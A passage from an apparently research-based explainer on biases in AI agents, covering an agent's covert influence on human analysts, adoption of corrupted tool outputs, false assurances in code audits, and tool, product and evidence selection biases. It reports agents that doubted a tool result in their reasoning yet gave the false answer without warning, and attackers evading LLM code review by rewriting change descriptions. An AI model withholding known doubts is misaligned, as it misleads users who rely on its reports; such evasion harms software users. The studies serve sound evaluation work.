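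*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the paper by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin behind the post, found that analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions. Without any influence, the rate would be 50%, because the coin is as likely to pick the analyst's own preference as the alternative. The paper also reports an effect of 72 percentage points, which is the difference if 86% choose option A when the agent favours A and 14% choose it when the agent favours B. Across the four decisions, agreement ranged from 81% for which farms to include to 92% for the productivity measure, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report.

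Some of this could be analysts with no view of their own using the agent to break a tie. But Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, reports that analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them.

The effect on the final recommendation was much weaker. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured something else. With about 25 analysts in each group, the difference is four or five people. The main analysis, which adjusted for the analysts' characteristics, gave an effect of 17 percentage points and a p-value of 0.069. TecnoAndroid notes that this p-value came from a one-sided test, which counts only results in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value.

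By that stage the analysts had a numerical estimate and a threshold to compare it with, which left less room for persuasion. However, the agent had already influenced the choices behind the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue the programme using only the agents' assigned leanings on the analytical decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The difference is about ten people at most, so the finding needs replication, but it suggests that an agent can affect a conclusion through the steps before it.

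The experiment shows that the agent strongly influenced the analysts, but not that they made mistakes. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that over-reliance usually means accepting a wrong recommendation, and here both options were defensible. The analysts also had no way to know that a coin had chosen the agent's position, whereas subjects in the wheel of fortune experiment could see the spin. A good, honest argument is a reason to change one's mind, so the influence was a bias only if the analysts gave the agent's opinion more weight than it deserved.

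The size of the influence may not carry over to ordinary work either, since the team deliberately gave the agents strong leanings and tested only one model, Claude Opus 4.8, on one task. Of the 11 other analysts who chose to work without an agent, six made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used one. The 11 also had less experience on average, so the comparison can't show that the agent prevented errors.

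The analysts' later explanations are more worrying, because they would have given a supervisor little idea how much the agent had contributed. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

This matters for Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which mentions automation bias by name. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of a possible tendency to over-rely on their output. The duty does not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date covers AI built into regulated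 products. The analysts' accounts suggest that this awareness may be hard to achieve, because people can know they are working with an agent and still not notice, or not mention, which of their reasons came from it.

### Agents that receive corrupted results

An LLM agent is in the analyst's position whenever it calls a tool. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools and altered the part of each tool's output that contained the answer.

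The first tool was web search, which the agents used to answer 418 factual questions, choosing their own queries. Another model rewrote the results so that a false answer fitted naturally into the text. For the question "Who is chancellor of Germany?", the plausible false answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. The second tool was a sub-agent, a separate LLM that summarised a document without showing the agent its text. In the altered summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind most LLMs, convolution replaced attention. The third tool was a code executor, which ran the agent's code for 300 arithmetic problems and returned a wrong number.

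The adoption rate is the share of runs with false tool output in which the false content reached the agent's final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on items the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives averages over the 14 models for plausible false content.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
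| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| LLM sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

A high adoption rate does not by itself show over-reliance. An agent that doesn't know who the chancellor is should believe its search results, so it will reasonably adopt a false answer when they are false. The override rate excludes most of these cases. An agent that can name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but answers Albert II after reading a search result, has abandoned a correct answer for the tool's false one. All 14 models knew about Laika, and several made this mistake.

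In search, knowing the answer makes the models less likely to adopt the tool's answer but usually doesn't prevent it. A rough calculation from the averages puts adoption at about 56% on questions the models could answer unaided, compared with about 82% on those they couldn't. The estimate for the sub-agent is less certain than the others because it rests on only 45 documents, and its override rate has a 95% interval of 15% to 41%.

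Even the override rate can overstate the fault, because it depends on knowing which answer is correct, and the agent doesn't know that. Suppose an agent gets 55% of questions right unaided and web search gets 95% right, with independent errors. When they disagree, the odds in favour of search are (0.95 × 0.45) to (0.05 × 0.55), or about 16 to 1. An agent that knew only these averages should follow search every time, so it would have an override rate of 100% without any error of judgement. An override looks like a mistake only if the agent had another reason to doubt search, such as high confidence in its own answer or something odd in the result.

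Yang and colleagues also tested less plausible corruptions. For some search questions, they substituted the answer to an unrelated question, so that the results named "11" as the German chancellor. Agents still adopted 12.6% of these answers, compared with 36.9% of invented answers, such as a chancellor called Teslan Fengrave. The difference may arise because an invented name at least has the right form for the question.

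In the plausible version of the arithmetic task, the corrupted number was the true result multiplied or divided by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and half of the factors should be below about 1.1. A true result of 200 might become 220, which is hard to detect without redoing the calculation. In the implausible version, the factor was between 2 and 101, and typically about 11. Adoption of the corrupted number fell only from 35.5% in the plausible version to 24.5% in the implausible one, although a rough estimate would expose most of the implausible errors.

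Models were less likely to adopt a wrong number when its sign was reversed. In the plausible version, half of the corrupted numbers had the wrong sign. On problems they could solve alone, models adopted roughly half of the wrong numbers that had the right sign, which implies that they adopted only about one in six of those with the wrong sign.

### Whether the tool matters

An agent shows automation bias in the strict sense only if it believes content more because a tool returned it. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving models the same false content as a tool result, as information from the user, or under a heading that marked it as context. With the code executor, models adopted the false content much more often when it was presented as a tool result. With the sub-agent, they adopted it at similar rates in all three presentations, and with web search, the rate rose only under the context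 heading.

So automation bias in the narrow sense has clear support only for computation. For search results and summaries, the models seem to believe false text in their context regardless of its source. This agrees with ClashEval, an earlier study that placed false passages directly in the prompt. Liu and Gao report that models in that study adopted false content over their own correct answers in more than 60% of cases, close to the 56.4% override rate in search.

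A model's trust in one tool is also a poor predictor of its trust in another, so a single score for automation bias would hide the differences between tools. Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, adopted 4.9% of plausible false results from the code executor but 67.7% from web search. GPT-5.4 mini adopted 23.9% of the sub-agent's false claims and 48.8% of the false calculations, although it could do 93.1% of the arithmetic itself.

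Agents sometimes notice that a tool result is wrong but don't tell the user. They often made more tool calls when the results were corrupted, especially with the code executor. In some trajectories, the model's written reasoning questioned the result and even stated the right answer, but its final answer contained the false one with no warning. Adoption counts don't distinguish these cases from ones where the agent noticed nothing, but the remedy is different because the agent already doubts the result and needs to report that doubt.

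On harder tasks, the override rate was 21.4% for word problems that required arithmetic and 91.9% for questions about long documents that a sub-agent had read. Some of the unaided correct answers to the document questions may have been lucky guesses, since the original questions are multiple-choice. When six models had to look up a fact and then calculate with it, corrupting both results cut accuracy from more than 98% to between 20% and 26%.

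### False assurances and false alarms

In some tasks, the agent has everything it needs to check the tool. Liu and Gao asked models to audit C and C++ functions for security holes using notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. For each risky operation, the notes listed the safety checks that the function always performs first. The model also had the function's code, so it could confirm or refute every note.

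The functions came in pairs, one vulnerable and one with the hole repaired by adding a check. The models audited them under six conditions:

- no notes
- all the true notes
- only the true notes about the operations that the repair affected
- only true notes about other operations
- a false assurance, in which the notes on the vulnerable function list a check that isn't there
- a false alarm, in which the notes on the repaired function list its check as missing

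The 16,572 audits covered 916 pairs and 11 model configurations. Comparing false notes with true notes about the same operations separates the effect of the notes being false from the effect of having notes at all.

True notes raised accuracy by only 0.02 (95% interval −0.03 to +0.07). False assurances lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by 11 points in deepseek-chat and by 13 to 19 points in four of seven other models. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the models looked for the check and found it. In their written answers, the models also disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances.

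Accuracy alone is a poor measure of this difference. A model that calls 95% of repaired functions vulnerable has only 5 points left for a false alarm to move it, so it will appear resistant however much it trusts the notes. Liu and Gao therefore used a direction-aware measure, which tracks how far verdicts move towards the false claim, relative to true notes about the same operations. These invented figures show the idea:

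| | With true notes | With the false note | Movement towards the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions called safe, false assurance | 40% | 60% | +0.20 |
| Repaired functions called vulnerable, false alarm | 50% | 54% | +0.04 |

The asymmetry is 0.20 − 0.04, or +0.16. That matches the average Liu and Gao found in seven new models from four vendors (95% interval +0.10 to +0.24). They fixed the hypothesis before collecting these data.

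The measure reduces the problem of limited room but doesn't remove it, as they acknowledge. Suppose a model calls 90% of all functions vulnerable, which is odds of 9 to 1. If a false assurance divides the odds by three, the share falls 15 points to 75%. If a false alarm multiplies the odds by three, the share rises only about 6 points, to about 96%. The model's asymmetry would still be about +0.09, even though it gives both kinds of note the same weight.

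Limited room can't be the whole explanation. It could reduce the effect of a false alarm to zero, but it couldn't make the models more accurate, and it doesn't explain why they disputed alarms but accepted assurances. A simpler explanation is that an alarm directs the model to a particular line of code, while an assurance gives it a reason not to check.

The models followed wrong advice in both conditions, so these are errors of commission, even when the result is a missed vulnerability. A preliminary experiment came closer to showing errors of omission. In it, deepseek-chat judged 10 of 30 pairs correctly without notes and 11 with them. When the notes took the form of a checklist to work through, it got only five or six right, because it called more functions safe once it had dealt with every item. It seems to have treated the list as complete, like a reader of mammograms who skips the unmarked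 areas. Thirty pairs is a small sample, but the pattern is worth testing on a larger one.

Developers complain most about a code analyser's false alarms, and they increasingly use LLMs to filter them. The analyser's assurances that code is safe get less attention but do more damage, and an attacker would also prefer a false assurance to a false alarm. Liu and Gao describe work by Alexopoulos and colleagues, who hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from working LLM review systems by refining the descriptions attached to code changes.

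### Getting an agent to check

Evidence conflicts on whether telling an agent to verify what it receives helps. Yang and colleagues found that such prompts reduced adoption of results from all three tools and largely preserved accuracy when the results were correct. Labelling a tool's reliability as low also reduced adoption in every model they tested, though it only partly solved the problem in web search. Further training gave limited gains.

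Liu and Gao also found that an instruction presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points on their study set, but the gain did not replicate on code they had held back. They tried eight ways of presenting the evidence, and the best of eight will usually look better than it really is. The tasks also differ, because an agent with a search engine can follow the instruction by searching again, while a code auditor has to reread the function, and nothing in the record forces it to do so carefully.

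A separate checking step worked better. The model first checked each note against the code in a separate call, without having to give a verdict on the function. Notes that failed this check were then marked as refuted in the audit prompt. On 300 unseen pairs with false assurances, this raised accuracy by 12 points (p = 0.002), and it did not reduce accuracy when the notes were true. In a second model, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant, so the step may help that model a little or not at all.

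Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to studies that Liu and Gao review, and explanations reduce it when checking them is easier than doing the task alone. Mediafax reports that the analyst study similarly proposes asking for the expert's opinion before the agent gives its own.

### Whether stronger models defer more

Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, report that better models do not solve the problem by themselves. They gave agents a graph neural network (GNN), a program that classifies an item using its own features and those of the items it is linked to. The agents had to sort scientific papers in a citation network into 40 subjects. They ran on four sizes of Qwen2.5, a model family from 2024.

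The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, could hardly operate the tool. The agent's answer matched the GNN's 60% of the time with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 97% with the 3-billion-parameter model and 98% with the 7-billion-parameter model. Wang and Vemuri conclude that models defer more completely as they become more capable.

Whether that deference is a fault depends on the agent's alternatives. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on papers grouped by how many of their neighbours in the network share their subject. A separate agent had no GNN but could look up the neighbours' subjects.

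| Neighbours with the same subject | Agent with GNN | GNN alone | Agent without tools | Agent with neighbour lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 29% | 30% | 16% | 13% |
| 30% to 70% | 44% | 44% | 20% | 40% |
| 70% or more | 71% | 71% | 42% | 81% |

In every row, the GNN was much more accurate than the model's own reasoning, so an agent that had to choose between them was right to follow the GNN. Neighbour lookup did better in the last row, but the agent with the GNN didn't have that tool. The 1.5-billion-parameter model disagreed with the GNN more often, out of incompetence rather than scepticism, and scored 12 to 28 points below it as a result.

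Wang and Vemuri measure what they call the cost of deference by comparing the agent that has the GNN with an oracle, a hypothetical selector that knows the answers and picks whichever agent got each paper right. The oracle scored about 66% overall, against 48% for the GNN agent. When Wang and Vemuri tried to choose between the agents using only information available at the time, their best estimates of the achievable accuracy were only 3 to 6 points above the GNN agent's. No rule they found could therefore recover most of the gap.

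A better criticism is that the agent didn't look for reasons to doubt the label. It could make up to six calls, and the tool could also return an anomaly score meant to flag papers the GNN had probably got wrong. In 83% of cases the agent made one call, read the label and stopped. The prompt required it to consult tools before answering but didn't limit it to one call.

Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted false content less often. The table gives adoption rates for plausible false content in five pairs of models, with the smaller model first.

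| Models | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30B and 235B | 81.9%, 75.7% | 42.2%, 38.6% | 52.2%, 37.9% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning, 30B and 235B | 63.1%, 57.7% | 32.5%, 35.5% | 39.4%, 19.2% |
| Gemma 4, 12B and 31B | 78.9%, 66.0% | 61.4%, 22.5% | 21.0%, 20.4% |
| GPT-5.4, nano and mini | 83.4%, 72.0% | 40.5%, 23.9% | 60.4%, 48.8% |
| GPT-OSS, 20B and 120B | 81.4%, 77.2% | 54.9%, 28.6% | 54.6%, 58.0% |

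The larger model did better in 13 of the 15 comparisons. The Qwen3 models also adopted less from each of the three tools when they wrote out their reasoning.

These findings may be compatible because the studies measured different things. Wang and Vemuri measured agreement with a tool that had more knowledge than the agent, while Yang and colleagues measured acceptance of answers that were always false and that the agent could often have corrected. The studies also tested models of different sizes. Below 7 billion parameters, increasing a model's size may mostly improve its ability to operate a tool and copy the answer correctly, and only larger models may have enough knowledge to contradict the tool. This remains a guess because nobody has yet run one model family through both tests. Even large models still accept many false answers. On a subset of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet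 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted about half of the plausible false answers, with override rates between 33% and 40%.

Some models said they trusted human experts more than algorithms, yet delegated to the algorithms. A questionnaire would have classed these models as wary of automation, so asking models how much they trust a tool is not enough to test for automation bias. The models' choices matter more for predicting what an agent will do, but they are automation bias only where the algorithm's record didn't justify them.

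## Selection bias in choosing options, tools and evidence

"Selection bias" can mean a fault in choosing among options or a fault in gathering evidence. An agent that always calls the first of several equally good weather services shows option-selection bias, and one that reads mainly the favourable reviews of a hotel shows evidence-selection bias. A tester detects option-selection bias by counting how often the agent picks each of several equal options, and evidence-selection bias by comparing what the agent read with what it could have read.

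Biased evidence selection by an agent resembles selection bias in statistics, where a sample misrepresents its population. Suppose 60% of a hotel's several thousand reviews are favourable, and an agent is twice as likely to open a favourable review as an unfavourable one. Then (0.6 × 2) / (0.6 × 2 + 0.4), or 75%, of the reviews it opens will be favourable. Opening a few hundred more in the same way would make the agent more confident in this figure without correcting it.

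In survivorship bias, cases are missing from the sample because they failed. An agent that researches whether restaurants do well without tipping will mostly find restaurants that are still open. It could read every page its search returns and still be too optimistic, because the skew is in the available pages, not in how the agent chooses among them.

An unrepresentative sample isn't always a fault. A research agent is right to read a company's filing and skip nine news stories about it, even though the filing isn't typical of the ten sources. The skew matters when the evidence left out would have changed the answer.

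### Choosing among interchangeable tools

The use of "selection bias" to describe how models choose options comes from research on multiple-choice questions. Two separate studies in 2023 and 2024, one by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka and the other by Zheng and colleagues, showed that models' answers depended on the order of the options. Wei and colleagues found that the tokens used at each position also mattered. These questions have right answers, so a bias shows up as a change in accuracy when the options are reordered.

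*BIASBUSTERS* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared models' choices among equivalent tools with an even split, since no choice could be marked right or wrong. The tools were real web services from an online marketplace, sorted into 10 groups of five that did the same job, such as weather forecasting or translation. GPT-4 wrote 100 requests per group that all five tools could handle, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. The model saw the tools' names, descriptions and parameters, reasoned briefly and called one. Each request ran five times with the list rotated, so that every tool occupied every position once.

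Because of the rotation, the same choices can be counted by provider and by position. The first count shows whether a model favours one service regardless of where it is listed, and the second shows whether it favours one place on the list. Blankenstein and colleagues measured each count's total variation distance from an even split, which is the share of choices that would have to change to make the split even, and averaged the two distances.

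| Model | Provider preference | Position preference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

An average of 0.377 indicates strong bias, because a model that always called the same provider would average only 0.4, scoring 0.8 for provider and 0 for position. A model that always called the first tool would score the reverse. The average is also the same for DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 mini, although position affects DeepSeek's choices considerably more. The separate provider and position columns are more useful, especially because the two biases need different remedies. Shuffling the list evens out the positions but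 does not remove a preference for one provider.

The balance between the two preferences varied with the task. For geocoding, which turns addresses into coordinates, every model heavily favored one provider. Position tended to have more influence in groups where no provider dominated, as one would expect if it works mainly as a tie-breaker.

Whether an uneven split is a mistake depends on whose interests are considered. If five services are equivalent, a user loses nothing when the agent always calls the same one, though the other four providers lose business. The user is worse off only if the favourite is slower, more expensive or less reliable. The services may not have been fully equivalent, since Blankenstein and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 mini had trouble using one of the weather services. The newer and larger models also tended to favour the same providers, possibly because the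 models share a bias or because those providers have clearer documentation.

### What makes a model prefer one tool

Blankenstein and colleagues first looked for features that predict a tool's popularity, such as its age, its number of parameters and how closely its description resembles the request. Resemblance was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.41 for Qwen3 and 0.33 for Gemini but only 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini. This is weak evidence, because the seven features together explained 14% of the variation in GPT-4.1 mini's choices, about as much as seven random features would explain by chance among 50 tools.

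The experiments on the tools' texts are more convincing. Scrambling the descriptions and parameters moved 45% of Gemini's choices to a different tool, and scrambling only the favourite tool's description moved 42%. Changing names had smaller and less predictable effects. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools reversed their popularity in one group, partly shifted it in another and barely changed it in a third. A provider can therefore get more calls by rewriting a tool's description, but not reliably.

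The model's choices became more concentrated when the descriptions were gibberish, even though it had less reason to prefer any tool. Some of the preference evidently comes from cues other than the meaning of the description, and training may be one source. Blankenstein and colleagues further trained the small model Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens of text that promoted one language-identification service. The service's share of calls rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, still below the 20% that an even split would give.

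Their remedy uses a second model, Qwen3-14B, to reduce the list to the tools that can handle the request, and the software then picks one of these at random. With GPT-4.1 mini, this cut the provider distance from 0.338 to 0.108 and the position distance from 0.422 to 0.079. The filter almost never let in an unsuitable tool, but it missed 11% of the suitable ones, and the bias would return if it kept missing the same tool. Random choice also ignores any knowledge of which tool works better, so it is better suited to a marketplace that wants fairness than to a user who wants the best service.

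All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and results like these can change quickly. At one point, DeepSeek's choices varied unusually widely between runs because the company replaced the model behind the same name during the experiment. A tester who doesn't record the exact version could mistake a model update for a change in bias.

### Shopping agents

Products on a shop's page differ in price and quality, so an even split is no longer the right standard. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) therefore randomised the page in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* Their mock shop shows eight products in two rows of four, and the agent buys one for a customer with no stated requirements. For each of eight product categories, the software created 500 versions of the page by shuffling the positions, varying the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and assigning badges at random. Position is then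 unrelated to quality, so any average effect of position violates invariance.

They fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool for analysing choices. Each product gets a score U, the sum of the effects of its features, and the probability that the agent buys product j is

P(j) = e^U(j) / (sum of e^U over all eight products)

If all eight products were identical and position had no effect, each would sell 12.5% of the time. The fitted scores give the following shares.

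| Model | Best position | Share there | Worst position | Share there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

All three models choose more often from the top row, but each favours a different column, so a shop couldn't correct for the bias with a single rule. The bias also changes between versions, as an earlier release of Gemini 2.5 Flash chose more often from the bottom row. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the bias, and position still affected their choices when they received a plain text list instead of a picture of the page.

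A product's price is part of its score, so one can express any other effect as a price change. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.224 to the score, and the price subtracts 1.623 times its logarithm. A seller who moves to the top row could multiply the price by e^(1.224/1.623), or about 2.1, and sell as often as before. With Gemini, the same move offsets a 17% price increase. An "Overall Pick" badge from the shop offsets a price increase of 92% with Claude, 65% with GPT-4.1 and 138% with Gemini.

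Placing a high value on the badge isn't necessarily a bias. The software assigned badges at random, but the agents couldn't know that, and in a real shop a recommendation may be evidence of quality. As with the expert label, the right weight depends on the source's record. A "Sponsored" tag made all three models slightly less likely to buy, which also seems sensible.

Allouah and colleagues also tested models on choices with a clearly correct answer. Seven of the eight products were identical, and the eighth differed only in being cheaper or better rated. When its rating was 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4o chose another product 71.7% of the time, compared with 87.5% for random choice, while Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the better-rated product. When the eighth product was 1% cheaper, GPT-4o failed to choose it more than 25% of the time. Larger differences reduced the errors.

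### Discounts, countdowns and other sales tactics

The cues shops use to hurry people into buying appear to work poorly on agents. In *Research*, an article for Harvard Business Review, Sabbah and Acar (2026) tested eight common promotional tactics on four models, and only star ratings consistently made the agents more likely to buy. *Economía del comportamiento*, a column in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, reports that scarcity messages, countdowns, crossed-out prices and coupons had no consistent effect over thousands of simulated rounds and sometimes made the agents less likely to buy. Allouah and colleagues similarly found that an "Only 3 remaining" scarcity tag had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 and reduced Gemini's purchases.

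"No consistent effect" can mean that no model responded, or that models responded in opposite directions. The second case would still matter to a customer, who uses one model, not the average of four. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also found that a simple comparison at equal prices can mislead. It tested sellers' cues on seven models in 113,472 trials and measured how much extra an agent would pay for a product with the cue. Agents would pay one of the largest premiums for products described in terms of gains or losses, yet at equal prices they chose these products less often than ones with scarcity messages.

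Testers vary the price because choice rates have a ceiling. If an agent always picks the product with the cue when prices are equal, the tester can't tell whether the cue is worth 1% of the price or 50%. The premium can also mislead, because an agent that hardly notices prices will seem willing to pay a lot for anything. *A Cue's Hidden Price* therefore advises reading the premium alongside the model's sensitivity to price and doesn't rank models by a single score.

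Weaker models may be more easily persuaded by sellers' claims. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) had businesses in a simulated market add invented awards or customer numbers to their descriptions. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly ignored these claims, while the small models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B sent more money to the businesses that made them.

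Sellers can also adapt to agents. When Allouah and colleagues had an LLM rewrite one product's description without inventing features, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised a mousepad's share by 21.8 points when GPT-4.1 was the buyer. According to La Nación, human shoppers' errors vary and partly cancel out, whereas millions of agents built on one model could all make the same error.

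### Taking the first offer

In Bansal and colleagues' market, some agents shop for customers and others sell for restaurants and building contractors. A customer's agent searches, exchanges messages with businesses, receives proposals and pays for one. The researchers made three businesses identical and varied either their order in search results or the order in which their proposals arrived.

The order of search results had little effect on the choices of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Qwen3-4B chose the third-listed business 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors. The order of proposals affected every model. Agents accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. In the most balanced result, for contractors, GPT-4.1 accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%.

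Bansal and colleagues describe this as anchoring on the first proposal, but they also say that the agents take the first acceptable offer without comparing it with others. The second explanation fits better where GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time. An agent that pays before a second proposal arrives has seen only one offer, so any error is in gathering evidence rather than in comparing offers. The times of payments and proposals in the trajectory would show how often agents pay this early.

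Accepting the first offer may not be a fault in this test, because the three businesses were identical and waiting would have gained the customer nothing. The habit does harm when a later offer is better, and another experiment by Bansal and colleagues suggests that agents do lose out. As the number of search results grew from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but that didn't improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list brings in more poor offers, which agents then accept because they arrive early. They did not test this directly, and the longer context could also have made the agents perform worse.

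### Searching with a wrong suggestion in mind

The clearest experiment on evidence selection is Xiao and Yu's test of planted hypotheses, which uses small fictional worlds like those in their work on document order. In one world, the agent has to find out who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three documents, presented as first-hand records from the time, name Dagny Vantiel, the right answer, while three later ones name Maren Corvane. The agent can make eight calls to search or open documents. In half the runs the user adds, "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?"

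A document that names Vantiel is counter-evidence to this suggestion. It can affect the answer only if a search retrieves it, the agent opens it, and the agent uses it properly. Xiao and Yu recorded the first two steps directly. For the third, they counted how often an agent opened counter-evidence and still gave the wrong candidate. The table compares runs with no suggestion to runs with the wrong suggestion, over about 200 worlds per model.

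| Model | Loss of accuracy (points) | Retrieved counter-evidence | Opened counter-evidence | Wrong answer after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 23% → 45% |
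| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | 1% → 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% | 5% → 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None detected | 75.5% → 75.5% | 73.5% → 75.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None detected | 79.5% → 80.5% | 76.5% → 78.0% | 1% → 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | None detected | 77.0% → 79.0% | 76.5% → 77.0% | 0% → 0% |

Luna and Sol failed at retrieval. When a search returned counter-evidence, Luna opened it every time and was no more likely than before to get the answer wrong. Qwen3-Next usually retrieved the opposing documents but did not open them. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku mostly opened them and failed at a later step. As in the test of document order, the figures for runs in which the agent opened a document are only descriptive.

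Luna's queries explain much of the result. With the wrong suggestion, 79% of them contained the suggested name, up from 14%. The search tool matches keywords, so a query about Maren Corvane tends to return documents about Maren Corvane. Luna's use of the name may reflect a preference for confirming evidence or just a habit of reusing the user's words, and Xiao and Yu say they can't separate the two. A search engine that matches meaning rather than words might return the opposing documents anyway, which would reduce Luna's loss.

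It is also uncertain whether this is confirmation bias, since deference to the user could produce the same behaviour. Correct suggestions raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points, with the largest gain in Luna. If a right guess adds 30.5 points and a wrong one subtracts 43.5, Luna benefits from users' guesses if more than about 59% of them are right. Following a well-informed user is often sensible. But this user expressed doubt and asked for a check, and an agent checks poorly if it searches mainly for the user's own answer.

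Xiao and Yu also had the agents state their own initial hypothesis, which is closer to what psychologists mean by confirmation bias. This did no detectable harm and helped GLM-5. However, the agents knew nothing about these fictional worlds, so they had little reason to hold on to a first guess. Models may be more attached to answers they have worked out. La Nación describes a Google DeepMind study in which models changed their first answer 13.1% of the time when they could see it and 34% of the time when it was hidden.

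### Why opening more counter-evidence can fail

To counter this bias, Xiao and Yu tried two instructions on six models that had received the wrong suggestion. One told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis, and the other told it to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Search for opposing evidence: opened / accuracy | Read both sides: opened / accuracy |
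|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 / +30.0 | +20.0 / +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 / +40.0 | +21.0 / +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 / +23.0 | +4.0 / +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 / +30.1 | +0.5 / +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 / −10.5 | +4.0 / −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 / −1.0 | −1.0 / −2.0 |

The first instruction suits Luna and Sol, which had failed to retrieve the documents. The second works less well for them, probably because an agent that has seen only Corvane's name can follow it by opening one document about Corvane. GLM-5 already opened the counter-evidence whenever it found any, so the instruction must have improved how it used what it read.

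MiniMax opened more counter-evidence and became less accurate. It had been choosing the wrong candidate in 45% of the runs where it opened counter-evidence, so opening more was unlikely to help, though that alone doesn't explain the decline. MiniMax may sometimes have already favoured Vantiel, so that an instruction to find evidence against its leading hypothesis sent it to the documents about Corvane. Xiao and Yu call these trials exploratory, but they are a good reason to measure accuracy too, because a developer who tracked only the number of opposing sources opened would have counted MiniMax as improved.

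An agent's earlier work can also narrow its search. Another of Xiao and Yu's experiments tested whether an agent would switch to a productive line of search when its context began with ten searches down a dead end. Qwen3-Next took the productive line in every run with no history, in 87% of runs after ten irrelevant searches and in 23.5% after ten dead-end searches. The irrelevant and dead-end histories were about the same length, so length accounts for only 13 points of the drop. Seven other models showed smaller effects of 4 to 17 points, and MiniMax showed none. In people, the sunk cost fallacy is often linked to having made the investment oneself. Describing the earlier searches as another assistant's work made no detectable difference here, so these agents seem to follow the direction of the search rather than defend a past decision.

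### Testing a guess

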